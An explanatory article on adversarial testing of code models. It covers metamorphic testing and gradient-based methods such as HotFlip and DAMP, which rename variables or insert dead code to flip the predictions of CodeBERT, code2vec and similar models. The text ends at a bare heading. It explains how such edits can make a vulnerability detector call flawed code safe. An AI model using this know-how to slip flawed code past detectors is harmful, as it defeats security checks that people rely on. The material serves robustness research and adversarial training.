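# How test inputs are found for code models: gradient-based, heuristic, search-based and reinforcement-learning methods

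## What is a test input for a code model, and why is it hard to find?

A code model is a machine-learning model that takes source code and predicts a label, a name, a summary or more code. Developers use such models to look for security flaws, find duplicated code and write documentation. A robust code model makes the same prediction for two programs that do the same thing, even if their text differs. To test this, a researcher applies a semantics-preserving transformation, an edit that changes a program's text but not what it does when run, and checks whether the prediction changes. The edited program is a test input. Even a ten-line function allows hundreds of millions of such edits, so the result of a test depends heavily on how the researcher chooses among them.

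Much of the research concerns three tasks. A clone detector receives two pieces of code and predicts whether they do the same job. A vulnerability detector receives one function and predicts whether it contains a security flaw. A code summariser writes a short English description of what a function does. *CodeXGLUE* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark suite that covers all three. Its clone-detection data come from BigCloneBench, which has more than six million pairs of matching Java functions. Its vulnerability data come from Devign, a set of 27,318 hand-labelled C functions from the open-source projects QEMU and FFmpeg.

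Four models are common targets. *code2vec* (2018) introduced the model of the same name, which splits a function into paths through its syntax tree (the tree a parser builds from the text), combines them into one vector and predicts the function's name from it. CodeBERT uses the architecture of the text model RoBERTa and was trained on code paired with English to fill in hidden tokens and spot replaced ones. CodeGPT, from the CodeXGLUE project, generates code from left to right. CodeT5 joins an encoder for the input to a decoder for the output, and was trained partly to recover the hidden names of variables and functions (*CodeT5-RNN*, 2026). Researchers fine-tune CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 on labelled examples of a task before testing them.

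These models are old, but *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still uses CodeBERT, CodeGPT and CodeT5 in its experiments. Newer systems have the same weakness. In *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), the kinds of rewrites developers make in ordinary work cut current coding agents' success rate by 32% to 38% on average, depending on the rewrite's purpose.

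### Testing without an answer key

Software testers normally compare a program's output with the correct output. Often nobody knows the correct output, which testers call the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed a way round it. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. On a large network, nobody can easily check that the route is the shortest. But if every connection runs both ways, the distance from a to c must equal the distance from c to a. So the tester swaps the endpoints, runs the program again and compares the two distances. If they differ, the program has a bug, even though the tester still does not know the true distance.

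*Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations* (2022) defines a metamorphic relation as a property that must hold across several inputs and their outputs. The original input is the source test case, and an input derived from it is a follow-up test case. For a code model, the source test case is a program, the follow-up is a transformed version of it, and the relation is that the model should make the same prediction for both.

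A test like this catches only inconsistency, so a vulnerability detector that labels every function safe would always pass, despite being useless. Researchers therefore start from labelled benchmarks and keep only the programs that the target model (the model under test) already gets right. The correct label carries over to the transformed program, so if the model's label changes, the new one is wrong. This holds only if the transformation preserved the program's behaviour, which is harder to guarantee than it sounds. The inference is also weaker for summarisation, because names are evidence of what a function is for. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023) cites the objection that a function with very different names ought to get a different summary.

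### Four transformations on one function

The Java function below counts how many numbers in an array exceed a limit.

```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int count = 0;
    int total = values.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < total; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit) {
            count++;
        }
    }
    return count;
}
```

Here is the same function after four transformations:

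```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    int total = values.length;
    int result = 0;
    int spare = 0;
    int i = 0;
    while (i < total) {
        if (values[i] > limit) {
            result++;
        }
        i++;
    }
    return result;
}
```

Renaming replaces `count` with `result` everywhere. Dead-code insertion adds an unused variable, `spare`. Loop rewriting turns the `for` loop into a `while` loop. Statement reordering moves the line that sets `total` above the line that sets the counter, which is safe because neither line depends on the other. Both versions return the same number for every input.

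In *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, Asgari, de Koning and colleagues (2025) reviewed 45 studies and counted 121 transformations. Renaming appears in 86.5% of the studies, dead-code insertion in 64.5%, and changes to control flow, such as the loop rewrite, in 58%. Changes to library calls appear in only 6%. Asgari and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to the fact that renaming and dead-code insertion are easy to automate and unlikely to break a program. They worry that tests built on these two changes miss weaknesses that deeper rewrites would expose.

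Renaming also makes models perform much worse. Lu and colleagues replaced the function and variable names in Python code with placeholders such as `arg0`, then measured how well CodeBERT could find the right function for an English query. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right function always comes first, fell from 0.869 to 0.507. *HEJ-Robust* (2026) compares the effects of eight code transformations on models that repair bugs. Renaming local variables had the largest effect, reducing the rate at which at least one of ten proposed repairs worked by between 50.5% and 57.3%. Swapping one kind of loop for another caused moderate drops.

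### The search problem

Let $x$ be the original program and $y$ its correct label. Let $p(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the target model gives to that label, and $T(x)$ the set of all valid transformed versions of $x$. The tester wants the version that lowers the probability most:

$$x^{*} = \arg\min_{x' \in T(x)} \; p(y \mid x')$$

A method can stop before reaching the minimum, because the test succeeds once any other label scores higher than $y$. Duan and colleagues use this objective for clone and vulnerability detection. For summarisation, they instead minimise the overlap between the model's summary and a reference summary.

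*Generating Adversarial Computer Programs using Optimized Obfuscations* (Srikant, Liu and colleagues, 2021) splits the search into two decisions, where to edit and what to put there. A site is a place where a transformation can apply. The tester may change at most $k$ sites, so $k$ measures the strength of the test. A candidate is a replacement name or an inserted fragment that could go in a site. The paper's example is a tiny function with five sites, made up of two variables to rename and three gaps that could take a print statement. Renaming one variable to `world` and printing "set" in the last gap changes the prediction from `foo` to `delete`.

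Formally, they treat the program $\mathcal{P}$ as a sequence of tokens. A vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds a 1 at each position that changes and a 0 everywhere else, and $\mathbf{u}$ holds the candidate for each position. The transformed program is then

$$\mathcal{P}' = (1 - \mathbf{z}) \cdot \mathcal{P} + \mathbf{z} \cdot \mathbf{u}$$

The left-hand term keeps the old tokens and the right-hand term supplies the new ones. A variable that occurs several times gets a 1 everywhere it appears, since renaming only some occurrences would break the program.

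The number of possible test inputs grows quickly with the number of variables a method may rename. The function `countAbove` has five variables (`values`, `limit`, `count`, `total` and `i`). Suppose a method has 60 candidate names for each. This is a realistic number, since *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) generated 60 candidates for every occurrence of a variable, though it then kept only the best 30. If the method renames a single variable, there are 5 × 60 = 300 possible test inputs. If it may rename any number of them, each variable has 61 options, its own name and 60 others, so there are $61^5$, or about 845 million, combinations.

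| Variables renamed | Ways to choose the variables | Combinations of names |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 | 300 |
| 2 | 10 | 36,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 2,160,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 64,800,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 777,600,000 |

Some of these are invalid, because two variables in the same function cannot share a name. If all five variables drew on the same 60 unused names, excluding the invalid combinations would still leave about 716 million. Testing each one takes a query, a single run of the target model on one candidate program. At a thousand queries a second, the full 840 million would take almost ten days. Du and colleagues attacked 4,000 programs per task, and at that rate 4,000 functions like this one would take more than a century. Inserting dead code adds more combinations. One gap that could hold any of 60 dead-code fragments, or stay empty, raises the total to about 52 billion.

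Trying each of the 300 single renamings can miss a combination that works, because edits interact. A model may keep its answer when either `count` or `total` is renamed but change it when both are. The tester also can't work toward such an input in small steps, because names are discrete, whereas a pixel in an image can be made slightly brighter. A failed search therefore proves little about the model, since a better method might have found an input that works.

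The tests described so far are untargeted, meaning that any wrong prediction counts as success. A targeted test has to produce one particular wrong prediction, chosen in advance. *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) gives an example with a Java function that sorts an array. code2vec originally predicted the function's name as `sort`, with a probability of 98.54%. When the target was `contains`, renaming the variable `array` to `ttypes` made code2vec predict `contains` with a probability of 99.97%. When the target was `escape`, adding an unused variable named `upperhexdigits`, with the existing names unchanged, brought the probability of `escape` to 100%. A human tester would be unlikely to guess either variable name. For a detector with only two labels, targeted and untargeted tests are the same, but the direction of the error still matters because an attacker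 who wants to hide a flaw needs the prediction to change from "vulnerable" to "safe".

### What the tester can see

How a method searches depends on what the tester can observe. With white-box access, the tester can read the target model's weights and compute gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would affect the score. With score-based black-box access, the tester sees the output probabilities but not the weights. With label-only black-box access, the tester sees only the final answer. Yang and colleagues argue that white-box methods are often impractical because companies run their models on remote servers and only let outsiders send queries.

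A test input is harder to find when the tester sees only the model's labels and not its scores. Suppose a detector labels `countAbove` safe with a probability of 0.97, and renaming `limit` to some candidate name lowers this to 0.81. A tester who sees the scores learns that `limit` matters and can build on that edit. With only labels, the tester sees "safe" both times. The detector could label all 300 single renamings safe, and the tester would not know which ones to combine.

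Summarisation does not fit this scheme neatly. Duan and colleagues assume that the tester sees only the generated text, not probabilities, and scores it against the reference summary. They also assume that the tester knows the correct labels and summaries. That is reasonable for a developer checking a model on a benchmark, and they say their main aim is controlled testing rather than a realistic attack on a live service.

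A tester without access to the target model's gradients can find inputs using a surrogate model that the tester controls, then try them on the target. An input that changes both models' predictions is said to transfer. Yefet and colleagues note that an attacker can train the surrogate on answers collected from the target.

### How to measure success and cost

The usual headline figure is the attack success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that a method manages to make wrong. Yang and colleagues define it over a set $X$ of programs that the model $M$ classifies correctly and that contain at least one local variable:

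$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{|\{x \in X : M(x') \neq M(x)\}|}{|X|}$$

Here $x'$ is the test input that the method produced from $x$. For models that output several tokens, some papers count wrong tokens instead of wrong programs, so their figures are not directly comparable with these.

The success rate's denominator excludes programs the model already misclassified, and there can be many of them. Yang and colleagues and Du and colleagues both used CodeBERT to detect vulnerabilities. Yang and colleagues' detector was right on 63.76% of the Devign test functions, so a 50% success rate against it would leave roughly 32% of all functions correctly classified. Du and colleagues' detector was right on 98.70% of programs from the OWASP Benchmark, so the same success rate would leave about 49% correctly classified.

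For summarisation, Du and colleagues, like Duan and colleagues, count a test as successful when the summary's BLEU-4 score falls to zero, which means that it shares no sequence of four words with the reference. This criterion is crude because a good paraphrase can score zero, and the three models that Du and colleagues studied averaged only 15 to 19 points out of 100 before any attack. A success rate of 80% on summaries is therefore not evidence that a model misunderstood 80% of the functions.

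Researchers commonly measure a method's efficiency by its average number of queries and its average running time, which can rank methods differently. Du and colleagues compared MHM, a sampling method that renames identifiers, with StyleTransfer, a set of structural rewrites. MHM used an average of 1,614 queries per program and StyleTransfer used 446, but StyleTransfer took 14.7 minutes and MHM took 4.4, because rewriting the code was slow. The number of queries matters most when the target is a remote service that limits or charges for them, while running time is the better guide for a model on the tester's own machine.

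The last quantity to report is the size of the edit. The variable change rate is the number of renamed variables divided by the number available, so renaming two of the five in `countAbove` gives 40%. The token change rate is the share of all tokens in the program, including keywords and operators, that were changed. Du and colleagues also measure how far the new text is from the old by counting changed characters and by comparing the vectors that CodeBERT computes for the two versions. A success rate is hard to interpret without the number of queries and the size of the edit, since a method can often raise its success rate by making more queries or changing more of the program.

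### What 45 studies have tried

Asgari and colleagues' review covers work from 2019 to September 2024. It sorts the methods by how they choose their edits.

| Family | How it chooses edits |
|---|---|
| One-pass | Applies fixed or random transformations, without feedback |
| Gradient-based | Uses gradients to find influential tokens and replacements |
| Sampling-based | Draws replacements at random, often guided by the model's confidence |
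| Evolutionary | Combines and mutates sets of edits, keeping those that score best |
| Transfer-based | Borrows features from a program with a different label |
| Embedding-based | Pushes the model's internal representation of the program away from the original |
| Miscellaneous | Includes tree search and reinforcement learning |

("Transfer" in this table refers to moving code between programs, not to carrying a test input from one model to another.)

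One-pass methods are the most common. On `countAbove`, a random one-pass renaming picks one of the 840 million combinations at random. Such a test takes little compute and can still expose weaknesses. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) reports results for clone detectors on code that had gone through a series of behaviour-preserving rewrites. Of 25 evaluations that started with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed clones and false alarms) above 90%, 21 lost at least ten points. But a one-pass test estimates how a model handles a typical rewrite, and gives a developer little idea of how it would handle the worst one. To estimate that, a method has to use information it gets from the model.

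The review also shows that results from different papers are hard to compare because the studies use different models, tasks and metrics. CodeBERT was a target in 15 of the studies, code2vec in 10 and CodeT5 in 6. Clone detection and function name prediction each account for 29% of the studies, and code repair accounts for 4.5%. The reviewers found more than 60 different labels for evaluation metrics, many used in only one or two papers. They ask researchers to compare the families of methods on shared models, tasks and datasets, and to report the query budget, running time and success criterion each time. For now, many of the direct comparisons come from teams promoting their own methods. Du and colleagues compared five existing approaches and then introduced another, while Yang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues each compared a new method with older ones.

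## How do gradient-based methods choose an edit?

A tester with white-box access can use one gradient computation to estimate how much each of the 300 single renamings of `countAbove` would raise the target model's loss (a number that is high when the model is wrong), without running the model on each one. Training a neural network uses the same computation. Training software works out how the loss would respond to small changes in the weights, then adjusts the weights to lower it. In a gradient-based test, the weights stay fixed, and the tester works out how the loss would respond to small changes in the program and looks for an edit that raises it.

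For a classifier, the loss is usually the cross-entropy, $J(x, y) = -\ln p(y \mid x)$, so raising the loss is the same as lowering the probability of the correct label.

### Why a token needs a one-hot vector

A neural network represents the word `count` as an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. To get the embedding, it finds the word's index in its vocabulary and fetches the matching row from a table. Suppose the index of `count` is 417. A gradient with respect to the index would measure how the loss changes as 417 increases slightly, say to 417.001, but the table has no row 417.001. Comparing the loss at 417 and 418 doesn't help either, because the order of the vocabulary is arbitrary and word 418 might be `zebra`. Yefet and colleagues point out that the derivative with respect to an index is zero almost everywhere.

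The solution is to write the number as a one-hot vector, which is as long as the vocabulary and has a 1 in place 417 and 0s everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the table picks out row 417, so the model's output stays the same. Software can differentiate this multiplication but not a lookup, as *ADAPT* (2026) explains for prompt optimisation in language models. The vector's entries can now change smoothly, for example to 0.99 of `count` and 0.01 of `result`, even though no program contains such a blend. For each name in the vocabulary, the gradient has an entry that estimates how the loss would change if a little of that name were mixed in.

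### The first-order estimate

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, turned these gradients into an estimate of what a complete swap would do. Swapping token $a$ for token $b$ subtracts 1 from entry $a$ of the one-hot vector $\mathbf{x}$ and adds 1 to entry $b$. Call this change $\mathbf{v}$. A Taylor expansion of the loss gives

$$J(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}) = J(\mathbf{x}) + \nabla_{\mathbf{x}} J^{\top} \mathbf{v} + \text{higher-order terms}$$

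Only two entries of $\mathbf{v}$ are not zero. Dropping the higher-order terms therefore leaves a simple difference between two entries of the gradient:

$$J(\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{v}) - J(\mathbf{x}) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_b} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_a}$$

The same estimate has a second form. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for a token equals that token's embedding $\mathbf{e}$ multiplied by the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position. So the estimated change is also

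$$(\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_a)^{\top} \nabla_{\mathbf{e}} J$$

A new name scores well if it lies a long way from the old one in a direction in which the loss rises steeply.

A variable usually occurs several times, and a renaming has to change every occurrence. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerable Code Search*, therefore add up the gradients at all the positions where the token appears and multiply the sum by $\mathbf{e}_b - \mathbf{e}_a$. For `count`, which occurs three times in `countAbove`, this takes three gradients in total and one multiplication for each candidate name.

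Ebrahimi and colleagues score every possible single swap with one forward pass (an ordinary run of the model) and one backward pass (the gradient computation), whereas a tester without gradients needs a forward pass for each swap. To find several edits that work together, they use beam search, which keeps the best $b$ partial solutions after each edit. For $r$ edits to a text of $L$ characters with an alphabet $V$, their search takes on the order of $br$ passes of each kind. Measuring every change exactly would take on the order of $brL|V|$ forward passes.

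Ebrahimi and colleagues mainly targeted a news classifier that reads text one character at a time. Using a beam width of 10 and changing at most a tenth of the characters, their method fooled the classifier on more than 90% of articles, even when a success required a wrong answer with at least 0.9 confidence. Swapping whole words was much harder because it can change the meaning of the text, as when "good" becomes "bad" in a film review. They therefore allowed only near-synonyms, and found successful examples for just 2% of correctly classified sentences. The gradient estimate is easier to use on code, because renaming a variable, even to something strange, doesn't change what the program does.

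### A vocabulary of four names

Take a toy detector with two labels that reads `countAbove`. The tester may rename only `count`, and the vocabulary offers three alternatives, `result`, `sum` and `flag`. Each name has an embedding of two numbers, $(a, b)$, and the loss depends on the embedding of the renamed variable in this way:

$$J(a, b) = 0.2 + 0.5a + 0.3b - 0.1a^2$$

The name `count` is at (0, 0). The loss there is 0.2, so the model gives the correct label a probability of $e^{-0.2}$, or about 0.82. The gradient there is (0.5, 0.3), so the estimated change in loss from switching to a name at $(a, b)$ is $0.5a + 0.3b$. This estimate leaves out the squared term.

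| Name | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss | Probability of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `count` | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| `result` | (1, 0) | +0.50 | +0.40 | 0.55 |
| `sum` | (1, 2) | +1.10 | +1.00 | 0.30 |
| `flag` | (0, −0.5) | −0.15 | −0.15 | 0.95 |

Here the estimate ranks the names correctly, with `sum` first. Renaming `count` to `sum` lowers the probability below one half, which changes the prediction.

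If `flag` moves to (4, 0) and nothing else changes, its estimated change is +2.00, the highest of the three, but its true change is only +0.40 because the squared term subtracts 1.60. The probability falls to 0.55, and the prediction stays the same. A tester who tried only the top-ranked name, `flag`, would record the model as robust, even though `sum` still changes the prediction.

The estimate is wrong here because it extends a straight line from `count`, and `flag` is far away. *A Survey on Adversarial Machine Learning for Code Data* (2024) describes a variant that divides the estimate by the distance between the two embeddings, so a name's score depends on its direction from `count` and not its distance. This overcorrects in the toy case, where `result` and `flag` each score 0.50 and `sum`, the only name that works, comes last at 0.49.

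Combinations of edits are a second weak point, because a first-order estimate treats the effect of renaming `count` and `total` together as exactly the sum of the two separate effects. Wang and colleagues use this to choose each replacement separately, without searching over combinations, but the estimate cannot detect a pair of names that works only together. Ebrahimi and colleagues reduce the problem by recomputing the gradient after each edit, so that the score for the second edit takes the first into account.

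### DAMP

Yefet and colleagues brought this approach to code with a method called DAMP (Discrete Adversarial Manipulation of Programs). It changes a single variable name, in these steps:

1. Write the variable's current name as a one-hot vector $\mathbf{v}$ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to it.
2. Take a step along the gradient: $\mathbf{v}' = \mathbf{v} + \eta \nabla_{\mathbf{v}} J(x, y)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step.
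3. Find the largest entry of $\mathbf{v}'$ (the argmax) and take the name it stands for, or take the names with the $k$ largest entries. Reject any name that the function already uses.
4. Rename the variable everywhere and run the model on the new program.
5. If the prediction has not changed, go back to step 1 with the new name as the starting point.

For a targeted test, the tester computes the loss as if the desired wrong label were correct and steps against the gradient, which makes that label more likely. To insert dead code, DAMP adds an unused variable with a random name at the end of the function and then renames it like any other variable.

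The vector $\mathbf{v}'$ is no longer one-hot. Its entries give a ranking of the whole vocabulary, with the new names in the same order as under the first-order estimate. The old name's entry starts at 1 and all others start at 0, so the step must be large enough for another name's entry to exceed the old name's.

Steps 3 to 5 form a breadth-first search, which tries all the names at one level before going deeper. Its width is the number of names DAMP takes from each gradient, and its depth is the number of rounds. For code2vec, Yefet and colleagues set both to 2. That gives at most six new names for a variable, two in the first round and two more from each of those in the second. In the second toy case, a width of 2 would be enough for the search to succeed, since DAMP would test both `flag` and `sum`. The search can still fail, because the loss of a neural network has many local peaks and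 for some functions no single renaming may work.

Yefet and colleagues tested DAMP on Java functions that code2vec had named correctly, and gave each competing method the same number of tries. The competitors included one that chose names at random and a word-frequency baseline, which looks for names that appear unusually often under a given label in the training data. The table shows the share of predictions that stayed correct under each untargeted attack.

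| Edit | DAMP | Random names | Word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename one variable | 6.0% | 34.1% | 53.5% |
| Add one unused variable | 21.8% | 54.9% | 84.0% |

The gradient clearly helps, but trying just a few random names also changed about 66% of code2vec's predictions. Much of DAMP's 94% success rate therefore reflects a model whose predictions almost any renaming can change. Yefet and colleagues suspect that adding an unused variable is less effective than renaming because it affects only a small part of the code, while a renaming changes every place where the variable occurs.

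Targeted tests are harder and separate the methods better. Yefet and colleagues drew ten target labels at random from those common in the training data. For each label, the frequency baseline picks the name with the highest share of its training-set appearances under that label. A third method, copying, uses the target label itself, or names with similar embeddings, as the new variable name. These are the success rates for renaming:

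| Target label | DAMP | Word frequency | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| `init` | 51.6% | 25.7% | 15.5% |
| `mergeFrom` | 89.6% | 91.0% | 27.2% |
| `size` | 21.7% | 22.1% | 0.5% |
| `isEmpty` | 21.0% | 1.9% | 11.4% |
| `clear` | 17.2% | 11.0% | 10.4% |
| `remove` | 36.9% | 15.2% | 15.1% |
| `value` | 23.3% | 28.2% | 0.2% |
| `load` | 44.4% | 14.5% | 13.3% |
| `add` | 31.4% | 13.3% | 7.1% |
| `run` | 48.5% | 59.1% | 4.9% |

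The frequency baseline beat DAMP on `mergeFrom`, `size`, `value` and `run`. The margin was tiny on the first two, but on `run` it was more than ten points, and nearly fifteen when the edit was an unused variable. The baseline needs the training data but no gradients. So when a few names strongly indicate a label, counting words can find them as well as using gradients can. DAMP, however, works across a wider range of labels.

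The names that DAMP finds also tend to look out of place. Yefet and colleagues built a filter that finds the variable whose embedding lies furthest from the average of the other names in the function, and hides it from the model if the distance is above a threshold. With the filter on, 74.4% of predictions survived untargeted renaming, up from 6.0% without it, while code2vec's F1 score on unmodified functions dropped by only about two points. The attacker in this test didn't know about the filter, and one who did could restrict the search to names that pass it.

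DAMP was much less effective against two graph neural networks, which read a program as a network of connected nodes. Their task was VarMisuse, in which the model is given a C# program with one variable blanked out and has to choose the right one from a few candidates. DAMP could only rename a variable that was neither the right answer nor the wrong answer it targeted. These models also read names character by character, so DAMP took gradients over characters and could generate any name. In one case, renaming `destination` to `scsqbhj` in a different method made the model fill a blank with `SourceType` instead of `DestinationType`. The two have the same type, so the resulting program would compile with a bug.

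| Model | Test | Survived DAMP | Survived random characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGNN | Untargeted | 58.0% | 96.2% |
| GGNN | Targeted | 69.0% | 97.8% |
| GNN-FiLM | Untargeted | 83.6% | 95.6% |
| GNN-FiLM | Targeted | 87.6% | 96.2% |

GNN-FiLM held up better than GGNN, even though DAMP had ten rounds against it and only three against GGNN. Yefet and colleagues suggest that code2vec is much weaker than either because it has fewer layers, has about 350 million parameters compared with GGNN's 1.6 million, and chooses among some 200,000 names, while the graph models choose among two to five variables. The experiment can't separate these explanations. The number of possible answers may well account for a good part of the gap, since a model choosing among 200,000 names can be wrong in many more ways.

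DAMP beats random guessing by a much wider margin on GGNN and GNN-FiLM than on code2vec. Random characters changed fewer than 5% of predictions. DAMP changed more than ten times as many on GGNN, but only three to four times as many on GNN-FiLM.

### Filling the holes in a transformed program

DAMP can rename a variable or add one, but a gradient cannot wrap a function in a try/catch block or unroll a loop. There is no smooth path from one syntax tree to another. Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, get round this by dividing the work. Their adversary tries out the structural changes one sequence at a time and leaves the names open, and then a gradient step chooses the names. They call the half-finished program a sketch and the open places holes. After adding dead code to `countAbove` and renaming `count`, the sketch looks like this:

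```java
int countAbove(int[] values, int limit) {
    if (false) { int HOLE_1 = 0; }
    int HOLE_2 = 0;
    int total = values.length;
    for (int i = 0; i < total; i++) {
        if (values[i] > limit) {
            HOLE_2++;
        }
    }
    return HOLE_2;
}
```

The adversary first puts a placeholder token in each hole. It then takes one gradient step like DAMP's, averages the gradients over each hole's occurrences, and fills the hole with the token that has the highest value. Different holes must receive different names. After doing this for every candidate sequence of transformations, it keeps the program with the highest loss.

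Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared filling holes using gradients with filling them at random for eight transformations. They attacked two models that predict function names: seq2seq, which reads the program as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq, a relative of code2vec that reads paths through the syntax tree. The table shows how many points each transformation took off the F1 score, which was 37.8 for seq2seq and 41.4 for code2seq before any attack.

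| Transformation | seq2seq, random | seq2seq, gradient | code2seq, random | code2seq, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add dead code | 4.0 | 7.7 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Insert print statement | 2.7 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 10.2 |
| Rename field | 2.3 | 5.4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Rename local variable | 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Rename parameter | 0.3 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Replace true or false | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Unroll while loop | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
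| Wrap in try/catch | 2.5 | 9.4 | 1.4 | 7.8 |

Unrolling a loop leaves no hole for the gradient to fill, so the two columns match. For the other edits, using the gradient usually does at least twice the damage. Inserting new code hurt these models more than renaming did, whereas Yefet and colleagues found the opposite for code2vec. One reason may be that this adversary picks the variable to rename at random.

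Longer sequences of transformations lower a model's score more. With five transformations in a row there are $8^5$, or 32,768, possible sequences, and Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled only ten for each attack. Even so, five transformations with gradient-chosen names cut seq2seq's F1 score on one Java dataset from 37.8 to 11.5. Five with random names cut it to 18.8, and one with gradient-chosen names cut it to 23.3. Across the eight ordinarily trained models, one transformation with gradient-chosen names lowered the score more than five with random names in four cases.

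To check whether ten samples were enough, a test on one robustly trained model used up to fifty, and the model's F1 score fell only from 29.7 to 27.4. Drawing a few more random sequences therefore adds little, but a rare sequence could still be far more damaging, since fifty is a tiny fraction of the 32,768 possible sequences. Computing time limited the number of samples. For code2seq, ten sequences for each of 20,000 programs took ten minutes to build, two hours to fill by gradient and another hour to evaluate.

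### Choosing the site as well

Ramakrishnan and colleagues choose names with care but leave the choice of variable to chance. Srikant and colleagues optimise both, using the two quantities from their formula for a transformed program, the vector $\mathbf{z}$ that marks which tokens to change and the vector $\mathbf{u}$ that holds the replacements. In a real program every entry of both is 0 or 1, and a gradient method cannot move between 0 and 1 in small steps. So they relax the problem and let the entries take any value in between:

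$$\min_{\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u}} \; \ell_{\text{attack}}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{z} \le k, \;\; \mathbf{z} \in [0,1]^n, \;\; \mathbf{1}^{\top}\mathbf{u}_i = 1, \;\; \mathbf{u}_i \in [0,1]^{|\Omega|}$$

Here $\ell_{\text{attack}}$ is low when the model is wrong, $n$ is the number of tokens in the program, and $\Omega$ is the vocabulary of replacements. The constraints limit the sum of the marks in $\mathbf{z}$ to $k$ and require the weights on the possible replacements at each position to add up to 1.

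Projected gradient descent solves the relaxed problem by repeatedly taking a step down the gradient, which may break the constraints, and then moving to the nearest point that satisfies them. Suppose $k = 1$ and a gradient step has left the marks for `count`, `total` and `limit` at 0.9, 0.5 and −0.1. These break the constraints because they add up to more than 1 and one is negative. Subtracting 0.2 from each and setting negative values to zero gives the nearest allowed point, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When the search ends, the method treats the marks as probabilities and samples an actual program from them, in this case most likely one that renames `count`.

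Srikant and colleagues tried two ways of organising the search. Joint optimisation updates $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{u}$ together. Alternating optimisation updates the sites with the replacements fixed, then the replacements with the sites fixed. An alternating round takes twice as much computation, but the method needed only about three rounds, compared with ten for joint optimisation.

They also found that the loss is jagged, so that a tiny move can reverse the direction of the gradient. Their remedy, randomised smoothing, replaces the loss at a point with its average over random points nearby:

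$$\ell_{\text{smooth}}(\mathbf{z}, \mathbf{u}) = \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\xi}, \boldsymbol{\tau}} \left[ \ell_{\text{attack}}(\mathbf{z} + \mu\boldsymbol{\xi}, \mathbf{u} + \mu\boldsymbol{\tau}) \right]$$

The vectors $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ and $\boldsymbol{\tau}$ are random noise, and $\mu$, set to 0.01, keeps it small. The implementation averages ten samples and adds noise only to $\mathbf{u}$.

One Python function shows what optimising sites and smoothing each contribute. The model correctly predicted the function's name, `call`. Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method renamed a randomly chosen variable, `key`, to `save`, which did not change the prediction. With optimised sites, the search chose the parameter `a` and renamed it to `copies`, but the prediction still did not change. With smoothing added, the search renamed `a` to `datetime`, and the model predicted `create`.

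The main experiment attacked a seq2seq model on 2,800 Python functions whose names it had predicted perfectly. The baseline is Ramakrishnan and colleagues' method.

| Method | Success, one site | Success, five sites |
|---|---|---|
| Random site and replacement | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Baseline (random site, gradient-chosen replacement) | 19.87% | 37.50% |
| Joint optimisation | 23.32% | 41.95% |
| Alternating optimisation | 23.16% | 43.53% |
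| Joint optimisation with smoothing | 23.95% | 48.70% |
| Alternating optimisation with smoothing | 30.25% | 51.68% |

These rates are percentages of output tokens, not of programs. If the correct name is `get_item_count` and the model predicts `get_item_size`, one token out of three is wrong. When 30.25% of tokens are wrong, the share of functions with at least one wrong token could be higher. These rates cannot be compared with DAMP's 94%.

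Optimising the choice of site raised success by three to six percentage points over the baseline, and adding smoothing to alternating optimisation raised it by about seven or eight more. The pattern on Java was similar but weaker, with success rising from 22.93% to 29.08% for one site and from 33.16% to 40.53% for five. Without smoothing, optimising the choice of sites hardly helped on Java when there were five. Some of the benefit of smoothing comes from extra computation, because each averaged loss takes ten evaluations instead of one.

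The zero for random replacement is surprising, because Ramakrishnan and colleagues' random adversary lowered a seq2seq model's F1 score from 34.3 to 29.3 on the same collection of Python programs. But that adversary tried every transformation and kept the most damaging one, whereas the random row here seems to come from a single draw. Srikant and colleagues also tested only functions that the model had named perfectly, which may be the ones it was most confident about. Their result is fair evidence that a single random edit rarely changes this model's prediction, but it doesn't show that random search fails when it has many tries.

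A stronger attack is also useful for training. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it learns and teaches it the correct label for each attacked program. Srikant and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way, one against the baseline and one against their best method, then attacked all three at a single site:

| Training | Baseline attack | Alternating | Alternating with smoothing |
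|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Against the baseline | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Against alternating with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training the model against the baseline attack improved its robustness to that same attack by less than two points. The model was better protected from all three attacks when it was trained against the stronger one.

### A change to the embeddings is not a program

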